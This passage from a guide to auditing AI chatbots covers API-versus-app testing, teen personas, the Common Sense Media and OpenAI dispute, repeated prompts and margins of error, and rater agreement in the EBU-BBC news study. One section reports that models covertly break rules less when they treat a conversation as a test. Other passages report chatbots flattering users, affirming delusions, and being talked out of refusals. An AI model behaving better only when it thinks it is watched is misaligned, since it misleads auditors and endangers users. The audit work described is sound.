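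ChatGPT's lower rate in the app may not be due to OpenAI's extra protections, because the app was running different models from the one tested through the API, usually a smaller one and sometimes a more powerful one. Steel and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the protections from the effect of the model. Gemini's five-point difference is about three conversations out of 60, which could easily be chance. The results give no sign that Gemini's app made it safer, but they don't show that the app made it worse.

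API results may also depend on whose API is used. Steel and colleagues used OpenRouter, a broker that passes prompts on to AI companies or to other firms that host those companies' models. Their figures could differ from what a developer would get by using an AI company's own API.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that OpenAI's chatbots behaved better through the app than through the API in some comparisons and worse in others. They tried 14 opening messages, about conspiracy theories, symptoms of mania and similar subjects, on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the app and the API. Another model played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants then scored bad behaviours, such as flattering the user or treating a delusion as true, and good ones, such as suggesting outside help.

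For ChatGPT-4o, the score for bad behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in the app, and the app suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more bad behaviour in the app than through the API. As a result, testing through the API exaggerated the improvement from the older model to the newer one. ChatGPT-4o's score for bad behaviour was three times ChatGPT-5's in the app, but roughly six times as high or more through the API.

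These figures are rough because each combination of model and route had only 14 conversations and the human raters agreed only moderately. The direction of the results is more reliable, since it stayed the same whichever rater's scores the researchers used. OpenAI describes the two API models in this test as versions of what its chat website uses, so they should have been unusually good substitutes for the website.

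Nobody can predict whether the app or the API will show the higher error rate, so an auditor who uses the API for most prompts should also run a random sample of them in the app. Publishing both error rates would let readers judge how well the API substitutes for the app on that subject.

### Accounts and personas

To test a chatbot through its app, an auditor has to invent a user. The chatbot's answers may change with that user's age on file, free or paid subscription, location and any chat history.

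For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and send back the answers. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of the answers that users received. On one multiple-choice medical question, the users between them received all four possible answers.

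The researchers plausibly attribute such differences to personalization, but they compared logged-in apps with a bare API, so hidden instructions and other layers could also have contributed. The later Stanford study found a gap even with memory switched off. The medical question was also atypical, because the researchers deliberately picked exam questions on which the API's answers already varied. Still, an audit that uses only blank accounts measures the answers new users get, although most users already have a history with the chatbot.

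Auditors often give their invented user a personality as well as an account. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers at this American children's advocacy group play teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible, they use accounts registered to teenagers, with the protections for that age switched on. (The group's AI institute takes some of its funding from companies whose products it rates.)

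Stating a persona's age in the account tests something different from stating it in the conversation. Registering an account with an age of 13 shows whether the protections for teenagers work, while typing "I'm 13" into an adult's account shows whether the chatbot detects that the user is a child. An API call carries no registered age, so the API runs in *Fake Friend* (2025), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, couldn't test account protections for teenagers. Steel and colleagues report that none of the four products in the Canadian audit checked users' ages, so a real child could lie about their age as easily as a researcher.

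Account settings also affect what an auditor sees. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists a "Reduce sensitive content" setting, which is on by default for teenagers. An auditor who keeps the defaults sees what most families probably get.

### Two alerts in 450 prompts

A dispute between Common Sense Media and OpenAI shows how much these details can matter. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. If a parent has linked an account to the teenager's, OpenAI promises to alert the parent in some high-risk situations. In October, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" after more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them sent before the launch. Testers sent 450 prompts after the launch from one account registered to a 13-year-old, and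 the parent received two alerts.

Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for pointing the teenager to crisis help, but comparing the two alerts with either number shows very little about whether the system works. OpenAI's alerts cover only suicide, self-harm, violence and eating disorders, while the prompts covered many other conditions. One alert was about suicide or self-harm and the other about disordered eating. Each came within an hour of the testing on that subject, so a parent would have found out about both problems. Critics can fairly complain that the alerts didn't include when the conversation took place, and that no more came as the conversations went on.

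A separate test could be much more damaging to OpenAI. Testers created more than a dozen new free accounts and linked each to a parent's account. On each one, they posed as one of four invented teenagers in crisis and wrote for between five minutes and an hour. No parent received an alert. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a particular message is.

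OpenAI objected that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, according to Fried's (2026) Axios report, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*. The company told Common Sense Media that linking takes about three hours, and it has since added the requirement to a help page. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its interpretation.

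Its note on the dispute omits the number of accounts in each group. If only one or two had been linked for long enough, the test mainly shows that parents get no alerts on the first afternoon and that OpenAI had failed to tell them so. That would be a real fault, but a much smaller one than the report describes. If half a dozen had been, the result would be strong evidence that alerts often fail on new accounts. A list of when each account was linked and when it sent its first worrying message would settle most of this.

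Even then, the theory about account history would still be a guess. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations in their history, but they were also older than the new accounts and paid rather than free. Any of these differences could explain the result. Common Sense Media also suggests that alerts may not work for a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months of homework and then mentions a crisis for the first time. That may be true, but neither group of accounts had a history like that. A better test would use linked accounts only for homework for several weeks and then start the crisis conversation.

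The two sides disagree about age prediction for a similar reason. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and wrote like young teenagers for seven days, using about 1,000 prompts. ChatGPT never moved the accounts into the teen version during that week. OpenAI told Axios that its system can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. The test therefore shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version after saying that they are 13, but it doesn't show whether the system would have moved the accounts eventually.

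Common Sense Media and OpenAI may both be right about crisis hotlines. Common Sense Media ran the same 201 crisis prompts before and after the launch, and the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. OpenAI says its own larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline information for users under 18. That data comes from real use, where the mix of conversations can change, while Common Sense Media used a fixed list of prompts. Fried's article gives no numbers for OpenAI's claim, so outsiders can't check it. Common Sense Media acknowledges the underlying model may also have changed between its two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the fall.

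### When a model treats the conversation as a test

Companies sometimes find that a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be being tested, and this can affect what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their reasoning treated the situation as a test.

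The effect on outside audits probably depends on the subject. Identifying a question as a test doesn't give a model the right polling day, so error rates on simple facts shouldn't change much. On safety questions the problem could be serious, because a chatbot that is more careful during tests will look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Many audit prompts are easy to recognize as tests. Some of the Stanford study's prompts put 25 worked examples before the question, which almost nobody does in a chat app. In one of the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, apparently typing the whole time. ChatGPT-5 kept sending encouraging replies, but these don't show whether it had identified the conversation as artificial.

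Wang and colleagues checked whether the account, chat history or time of day affected their results, but these checks don't show whether the chatbot behaves differently when a request looks like a test. An auditor could look for this by writing each request in two ways, once as a tidy test question and once as a casual message in the middle of an ordinary conversation. If the chatbot behaved better on the tidy version, that would be a warning sign, although the change in wording could also be responsible.

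### Rate limits, manual work and terms of service

Testing chatbots through their apps takes a lot of work. To avoid overloading the companies' sites and looking like bots, Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 prompts every three hours, and waited two hours whenever they got a warning to slow down. At that pace, one pass through their 1,458 prompts takes about 29 hours. Someone also had to log in to each account by hand. One site turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the software had to enter the text another way.

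Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants manually copy every message between the simulated user and ChatGPT. They ran 28 conversations of 20 turns each in the app, so the assistants had 560 replies to copy. This manual work is why their study is so small, and why so many other researchers choose the API.

Automation may also break a company's rules. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may forbid automated use of the apps even for research, and that anyone who repeats their study could face legal trouble. Typing by hand avoids that problem, but registering as an invented 13-year-old may still break a rule that users must give accurate information. A company that enforces such rules can close the accounts mid-audit.

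*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their products in good faith, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. The second promise may matter more in practice, since closing an account is much easier than going to court. Both promises would be voluntary, and how well they protected researchers would depend largely on who decides what counts as good faith.

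Other proposals would reduce the need to automate the apps. Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an API that behaves as much like the app as possible. Wang, Ho and Koyejo want companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic user profiles, so that tests can include realistic histories. Auditors would still need to check a sample of answers in the app itself, because the API models that Kirgis and colleagues tested were supposed to match ChatGPT but didn't.

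## Repeating the prompt

Auditors also have to decide how many times to send each prompt. ISD sent each of its voter questions to each model once. For *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent 60 prompts to ChatGPT's API 20 times each. The value of the 19 extra runs depends on how much the answers differ and why.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. It first adjusts those probabilities using a setting called temperature (T), by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 100%. In the earlier example about Bob Marley's home, the right year, 1986, had a probability of 70%, 1987 had 25%, and another year had 5%. A temperature of 1 leaves these numbers unchanged. At 0.5, 1986 rises to 88% and 1987 falls to 11%. At zero,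 the software always picks the most likely word, so it always answers 1986. In a long answer, one different word near the start can change everything after it.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid repeating prompts, unless the auditor wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. In the Marley example, an audit at temperature zero would record no errors, although three in ten people using the chatbot at a temperature of 1 would read a wrong year. If 1987 had been the model's most likely answer, even by a small margin, the audit would have recorded an error every time.

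Answers can differ even at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. AI companies' servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a given batch may produce the same output every time, but users can't choose which batch their request joins. When two words are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the chatbot produces, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how even requests sent one at a time can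 get different answers if the server reuses stored work from earlier ones.

Companies could remove these rounding differences, but their servers would run more slowly. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests produced 931 words or pieces of words per second. When just one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the speed for all of them fell to about 415.

Web search and routing can change a chatbot's answer much more than rounding can. A chatbot that searches the web may find a correction on Tuesday that didn't exist on Monday, and an app may send the same question to a different model the second time.

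An auditor using the API can choose the model, control web search and usually set the temperature, although Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* that OpenAI's o4-mini doesn't accept a temperature setting. Auditors can't control batches or stored work through either the API or the app. Żatuchin (2026) warns in *The Dice Roll Method* that companies can also change their servers, filters and routing without changing the model's version name.

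Auditors can't control everything that varies between runs and can only average over it, so the timing of the repeats matters. Twenty runs within a minute will probably all draw on the same search results, so they mainly measure the variation caused by random word choice. Runs spread over several days also capture changes in search results and routing, which users experience too. But if the company updates the model in that time, the average will mix answers from two versions.

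### How much answers vary

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues typed 13 prompts about Russian disinformation into the web versions of four chatbots in April 2025. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed about whether the false claim was true 3–4% of the time for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, and 17% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An earlier study of Perplexity and the predecessors of Gemini and Copilot found disagreement of up to 53%.

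The 3–4% disagreement rate mostly reflects how rarely these three chatbots failed, rather than how consistently they answered. Together they supported a false claim in only seven of 312 answers. If those failures had been spread across prompts at random, two runs would have disagreed only about 4% of the time. Gemini failed in 14 of 104 answers, and random failures at that rate would have produced 23% disagreement. Its actual rate of 17% suggests that some prompts were more likely than others to make it fail. The failure counts are very small, but they show why an auditor should never publish a disagreement rate without the failure rate.

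A chatbot can refuse most harmful requests and still respond inconsistently when a prompt is repeated. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that initializes the model's random choices). The model refused 83% of the time, but for 32% of the prompts it switched at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying.

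Newer models differ widely in consistency. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted how 340 people had answered two survey questions, ten times for each person. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement between runs and 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Gemini was among the most consistent models here but the least consistent chatbot in the disinformation test, so an auditor can't assume that a brand's consistency carries over to a new version or subject.

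Zhou and colleagues measured consistency on 99 programming problems in March and April 2026. They gave each problem to 16 models five times and had an automatic judge run the programs. On average, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times on 80% of the problems. The researchers used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, which probably made the models look more consistent than they would at the usual settings.

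In the most heavily repeated test, researchers from the RAND research institute, Harvard and a Boston hospital put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024. They asked each question 100 times through cloud services for developers. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time and low-risk ones 73%. None of the three models directly answered any question at the highest level.

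A 2026 review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, calls this study the "most methodologically robust evidence to date". Its 9,000 answers show precisely how those three models handled those 30 questions. But HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer didn't differ statistically between the very-low-risk questions and the low-, medium- or high-risk ones. Running each question 100 times couldn't make up for having so few questions at each risk level.

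*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three newer OpenAI models, asking each model the same 30 questions 100 times. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a rival mental health chatbot that they also tested. GPT-5.1 gave direct answers to 13.67% of the very-high-risk questions, while GPT-5 gave none. But that category has only six questions, and one of them drew a direct answer 81 times out of 100, while the other five drew only one in total. The researchers point out the outlier, but they also report a highly significant difference from their own product, using a statistical test that counts all 600 answers as separate pieces of evidence. The results show that GPT-5.1 had a problem with one question, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle other questions of the same kind.

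### Why repeats can't replace prompts

Suppose each prompt *i* has its own failure rate, *pᵢ*, which an auditor could find only by running it forever. Two things then make an audit's average error rate uncertain. The auditor might have picked unusually hard or easy prompts, and each prompt might have had a lucky or unlucky set of runs. With *n* prompts and *m* repeats of each, the variance of the average is:

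Variance = B/n + W/(n × m)

B is the between-prompt variance, or how much the failure rates *pᵢ* differ from one another. W is the within-prompt variance, the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). W is zero if each prompt either always fails or always passes, and largest if every prompt fails half the time. The standard error is the square root of the total variance, and the usual 95% margin is about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the result.

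Adding prompts shrinks both parts of the formula, but adding repeats shrinks only the second, so the variance can't fall below B/n however many repeats are run. Zhou and colleagues calculated that in their programming test, unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin for the typical model by only 14% compared with a single run.

An error rate alone doesn't determine how the variance divides between B and W. Keller and colleagues compared two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models gave more consistent results on individual questions about tables of data than on those about logical arguments, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeats would therefore help more with the logic questions.

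The right margin of error also depends on what the auditor claims. Both parts of the formula apply to a claim about similar prompts in general. If the claim covers only the prompts on the list, choosing them adds no random error, so the first part drops out and the variance is W/(n × m). The table shows the difference for an invented chatbot that fails 20% of the time, with B at 0.12 and W at 0.04.

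| Prompts | Repeats | Answers | Margin for these prompts only | Margin for prompts like these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±5.5 points | ±11.1 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | ±1.2 | ±9.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±1.2 | ±5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.2 | ±2.5 |

Running the 50 prompts 20 times each instead of once takes 950 more answers and narrows the wider margin of error by less than 1.5 points. Running 1,000 different prompts once each takes the same total number of answers and narrows that margin to 2.5 points.

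Auditors often go wrong by treating every answer as independent. The error this causes depends on the within-prompt correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), which is 1 if repeats of a prompt always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than answers to different prompts. For claims about prompts like these, the true variance is larger than the naive one by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

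Zhou and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.74, which makes the design effect for five repeats about 4. The naive margin of error, which treats the repeats as independent, is therefore about half as wide as it should be for claims about similar problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for claims about the 99 problems themselves.

An auditor can avoid estimating the correlation by averaging the repeats of each prompt and using those averages as the data. The same method works for closely similar prompts. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of when chatbots suggest professional help, used several rewordings of each symptom of depression or anxiety. It averaged all the results for each symptom and based its statistics on the 42 averages. The paper describes this choice as conservative because it treats all the prompts about a symptom as a single piece of evidence.

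### The 1,200 answers in *Fake Friend*

In July 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 20 prompts for each of three invented 13-year-olds, covering self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Researchers sent every prompt 20 times to "Chatgpt-4o-latest", the API model closest to the one in the app, at a temperature of 1. They judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful.

The 1,200 answers come from only 60 prompts, so they aren't independent. If they were, the margin of error would be just under 3 points. The published results don't give the number of harmful answers for each prompt, so outsiders can't calculate the correlation between answers to the same prompt directly. If that correlation is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.6 = 12.4. Multiplying the margin by the square root of 12.4 raises it to about 10 points.

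The report's appendix shows that a correlation of 0.6 is too low. Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful answer, so all 638 harmful answers came from 720 attempts (20 per prompt), a rate of 89%. The correlation must therefore be at least about 0.75, no matter how the harmful answers were spread among the 36 prompts. That makes the design effect at least 15 and the margin of error between 11 and 13 points when generalizing to similar prompts. For that purpose, the 1,200 answers give no more precision than about 80 answers to 80 different prompts.

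Even this margin may be too narrow, because some of the prompts are similar, such as the several that ask how to hide something from parents. The margin also covers only chance variation among prompts that the same researchers might have written in the same way. It doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives harmful answers to real teenagers.

For a claim about these 60 prompts alone, the figure's margin of error is at most 1.4 points, smaller than the naive calculation gives. A company could rely on the figure to check whether an update had fixed these particular failures. The Center's chief executive called the harmful outputs "reproducible", which is clearly right for most of the 36 prompts, because ChatGPT failed on them nearly every time.

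The report found that 53% of ChatGPT's answers were harmful and that 60% of prompts produced a harmful answer at least once. A heading in its key findings wrongly presents the first figure as a share of prompts (ChatGPT "generated harmful responses to 53% of prompts"). The two figures are close here, but they can be far apart.

### Failing at least once

If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it passes *k* runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that it fails at least once is therefore:

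1 − (1 − p)^k

If a chatbot fails on a prompt 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 runs. An auditor can truthfully report either number, but the second sounds far worse.

The average error rate is the better figure when each user asks once and each wrong answer does separate, limited harm, as with most questions about opening hours or tax allowances. How often a chatbot fails at least once in repeated attempts matters more when a single failure is enough to do the damage, as when a person seeking dangerous instructions can keep asking after a refusal. That figure also suits a company deciding whether to release a product to millions of people, some of whom will certainly ask the same question.

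Auditors have to apply the formula to each prompt separately and then average the results. If they use the average failure rate from *Fake Friend* instead, the formula predicts that almost every prompt will produce a harmful answer within 20 tries. Only 60% did, because ChatGPT answered the other prompts safely every time.

Twenty safe answers don't prove that a prompt is safe. A prompt that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 20 runs, so some of the 24 prompts that had no failures could have substantial failure rates. An auditor who counts a prompt as failed if any run fails must also report the number of runs, because a chatbot tested 50 times on each prompt will look worse than an identical one tested five times.

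Resending the same prompt also doesn't imitate a determined user well. When researchers used the 60 prompts in long conversations in the ChatGPT app, 45 produced harmful answers, compared with 36 when they sent each prompt 20 times through the API. The Center suggests that hidden instructions may make the app more compliant. Testers in the app could also talk ChatGPT out of a refusal, for instance by saying that the request was "for a presentation", which may explain some of the difference. The earlier conversation may have influenced its answers too.

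### Dividing a fixed budget

The best number of repeats depends on what a new prompt costs compared with another answer. A new prompt has to be written and its correct answer established, while another answer has to be collected and scored. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the smallest variance for a fixed budget:

Best m = √[(W/B) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an answer)]

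In the invented example, W is a third of B. If preparing a prompt takes an hour and a person needs ten minutes to collect and score each answer, the formula gives 1.4 repeats. In 100 hours, the auditor could run 85 prompts once or 75 prompts twice, with a margin of about 8.5 points either way. Running each prompt 20 times would leave time for only 23 prompts and widen the margin to 14 points. If software reduces the work of collecting and scoring each answer to the equivalent of 15 seconds, the formula gives about nine repeats.

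Auditors don't know W and B in advance, but a small pilot can estimate them. Żatuchin's work shows why the pilot matters. His first version recommended fixed numbers of repeats for studies of which brands chatbots recommend, and put the reliability of five runs at only 0.58 on a scale up to 1. He later found that those results came from artificial data that his software had generated. With the real answers to 250 questions, five runs scored 0.96 and one or two were enough to reach 0.8. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs scored only 0.27, with so much uncertainty that he couldn't recommend any number. He withdrew the fixed recommendations and now advises a pilot. (His company sells a product that uses the method.)

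For an ordinary claim about how often a chatbot fails, a sensible rule is to run every prompt two or three times and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts. The second run reduces precision only slightly, and the auditor needs it to estimate W. When good new questions run out, rewording the existing ones is usually more useful than repeating them unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) ranks these options in the same order for a multiple-choice exam, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

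An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous failure should instead run a few prompts many times. The auditor needs 59 runs of a prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 5% of answers, and 299 runs if the failure occurs in 1%.

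## Scoring the answers

Raters decide which answers count as failures. A rater can be a journalist, a doctor, a research assistant or another language model. Raters follow a coding scheme, the audit's written rules for sorting answers, and give each answer one or more codes, such as "significant issue" or "harmful".

The scoring rules should specify what raters check an answer against, which day's facts apply and how serious a fault must be to count. They should also cover awkward cases, such as the answers in NewsGuard's audits that repeat a false claim but add a caveat.

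Some faults would count under any scoring scheme. In an example from the EBU's study of news answers, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot in May 2025 who the Pope was. Copilot said that Francis was the current Pope and that he had died in April. In other cases, whether an answer is faulty depends on the rater. ChatGPT told the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". RTVE called this "a very relevant nuance", but many readers would consider the difference unimportant.

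Auditors deal with such cases by setting a severity threshold, for instance by counting an error only if it could materially mislead a reader. This reduces disagreement but doesn't eliminate it, because raters imagine different readers.

What raters know about a chatbot may also influence their scores. Someone who has heard that Grok is unreliable may read its answers more suspiciously than Claude's. Auditors can reduce this risk by hiding the chatbots' names, which researchers call blinding. Blinding works less well when a chatbot has a recognizable style.

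### How often raters agree

The usual way to test a coding scheme is to have two people code the same answers without consulting each other. In this invented example, they code 100 answers:

| | Rater B: failure | Rater B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: failure | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Rater A: acceptable | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, but they would have agreed on many of them by luck. If each rater flagged 40% of answers at random, both would flag the same answer 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and both would pass it 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). That makes 52% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond that:

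κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, anything from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate".

Kappa matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the raters again agree on 80 answers, but both flag only two, each flags ten that the other passes, and both pass 78. Chance agreement rises to about 79%, so kappa falls to 0.05. Each rater would still report a failure rate of 12%. Raters can therefore report the same failure rate while disagreeing almost completely about which answers failed.

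A high kappa doesn't prove that the codes are right, since two raters from the same newsroom may share the same blind spots. It also means little if the raters settled their differences before anyone calculated it. According to *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a guide to these statistics, researchers often define agreement in muddled ways. An auditor should therefore say which statistic they used and whether the raters had discussed their codes before agreement was calculated.

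### The EBU-BBC study

The 45% figure comes from a study that the EBU ran with the BBC and published in October 2025. The study shows how much results depend on scoring. The BBC had already tested the same four chatbots on its own. For this study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages.

The organizers started with a long list of the BBC audience's most common search queries and added data from the EBU. From these they picked the 30 core questions on which the most broadcasters had published something a chatbot could use. They didn't choose questions for their difficulty. The core questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?"

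Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, starting a new chat each time. The organizers told the broadcasters to begin every prompt with a request for their own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." Many of the broadcasters normally try to block chatbots from reading their websites but lifted those blocks for the test.

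Both choices make sense for studying how chatbots treat a broadcaster's journalism. They also make the test less like ordinary use, since few people name a preferred broadcaster before asking about the Pope, and chatbots usually have less access to these sites than they had in the test.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle rated answers in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of up to 120 answers, or 2,760 in all. After the organizers left out refusals, failed attempts and unrated answers, 2,709 remained. The broadcasters also rated 353 answers to questions of their own, which the headline figure doesn't include.

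The raters were 271 journalists from the participating broadcasters. They judged each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited pages supported the claims
- whether the answer kept opinion apart from fact
- editorializing, meaning opinions that the chatbot added and that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
- whether the answer gave enough context for a non-expert

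For each criterion, journalists could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The organizers supplied written and video briefings with examples of each level, and told the journalists to go by the facts on the day the chatbot answered.

The journalists were also not told which chatbot had written each answer, though some may have guessed. The German broadcaster ARD said that Gemini's changing ways of presenting sources "stood out the most", and Sweden's SVT noted that Copilot gave the shortest answers. But each journalist rated only about 11 answers on average, so they had little chance to learn to recognize each chatbot's style.

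### What the checks could catch

After the journalists had finished, a team at each broadcaster checked that every issue marked as significant was real and in the right category. The teams also checked the records of sourcing problems, and the central organizers checked the data again.

Checking only the flagged answers is good at removing false alarms, but it can't find significant issues that the journalists missed. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 answers have a significant issue, and that the journalists miss 40 of these and wrongly flag 60 of the other 600. They report a failure rate of 42%, close to the true 40%. If the checkers then remove all 60 false alarms and find none of the 40 misses, the rate drops to 36%, which is less accurate even though more of the individual answers are now scored correctly.

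The sourcing check and the central pass may have caught some of the problems the journalists missed, so the EBU's figure isn't necessarily too low. Checking a random sample of unflagged answers in the same way would have shown how many problems the journalists overlooked.

The EBU's published method doesn't describe two journalists independently rating the same answer, and it gives no kappa or other measure of agreement. The checking teams didn't provide independent second ratings, because they could see the original rating and sometimes discussed it with the journalist who gave it.

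This omission is serious because the results varied so much between broadcasters. Across the 23 sets, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 8% to 40%. Each set had about 118 answers, so chance alone would usually move a set's rate of significant issues by only about nine points in either direction. Chatbots may do worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may score more strictly than others. The EBU acknowledges that differences in how broadcasters applied the scale probably contributed.

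The EBU could have separated the two explanations with fairly little extra work. ARD, ZDF and Switzerland's SRF all rated answers in German, and four other broadcasters rated answers in English. If the broadcasters within each language had rated a few dozen of each other's answers, the EBU would know how much of the spread came from the raters.

The comparison between chatbots is sturdier. Every broadcaster rated all four, so a strict newsroom raised the failure rates of all of them.

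### How Gemini came last

"At least one significant issue" is a composite measure of several criteria, so an answer that passes on accuracy, quotes, opinion and context still fails if its sourcing is poor. The percentages below are calculated from the number of significant issues on each criterion, given in the EBU's appendix. The rates for quotes and editorializing cover only answers that contained a direct quote or drew on the broadcaster's material.

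| Significant issues | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General accuracy | 135 (20%) | 124 (18%) | 94 (14%) | 111 (16%) |
| Direct quotes | 28 (11%) | 8 (4%) | 59 (20%) | 33 (11%) |
| Sourcing | 160 (24%) | 104 (15%) | 483 (72%) | 101 (15%) |
| Opinion and fact | 51 (8%) | 40 (6%) | 41 (6%) | 44 (6%) |
| Editorializing | 17 (4%) | 19 (3%) | 64 (11%) | 41 (7%) |
| Context | 68 (10%) | 157 (23%) | 85 (13%) | 66 (10%) |
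| At least one of these | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |

Gemini had the fewest failures on general accuracy but came last by a wide margin on the composite measure, almost entirely because of sourcing. Of its 675 answers, 483 failed on sourcing, and only about 4% passed on sourcing but failed on something else.

Gemini's lead over Perplexity on general accuracy is small enough to be chance, and Gemini had the most trouble with direct quotes, so it would be wrong to call it the most accurate of the four chatbots. When the EBU combined general accuracy with the accuracy of quotes, each chatbot failed on 18% to 22% of answers.

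Excluding Gemini would also have lowered the headline figure, the share of answers with a significant issue, from 45% to about 34%.

The EBU counted an answer as a significant sourcing failure if it contained no link to a specific page, and 42% of Gemini's answers had none. Gemini also often credited a broadcaster with claims that its links didn't support. In one answer about the Los Angeles fires, it repeatedly cited CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. The EBU says the prefix, which asked for a broadcaster's sources, may have caused this, because Gemini seemed to respond to it by mentioning the broadcaster's name. If so, people who ask questions without the prefix will see the problem less often.

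When an answer fails if it misses any one of several criteria, adding criteria can only raise the failure rate. A chatbot that fails 10% of the time on each of five unrelated criteria will fail at least one of them 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Lowering the severity threshold has a similar effect. When the EBU also counted "some issues", the share of faulty answers rose from 45% to 81%.

The composite is a fair measure of how often a news editor would want to send an answer back, but a poor one of how often chatbots get the news wrong, for which the study's 20% figure for accuracy problems is much better. The EBU blurs the two on its web page for the study, where it writes that AI "routinely misrepresents news content" and lists the composite first among the findings. An answer without links may be hard to verify, but it hasn't necessarily misrepresented anything.

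### Broadcasters as judges

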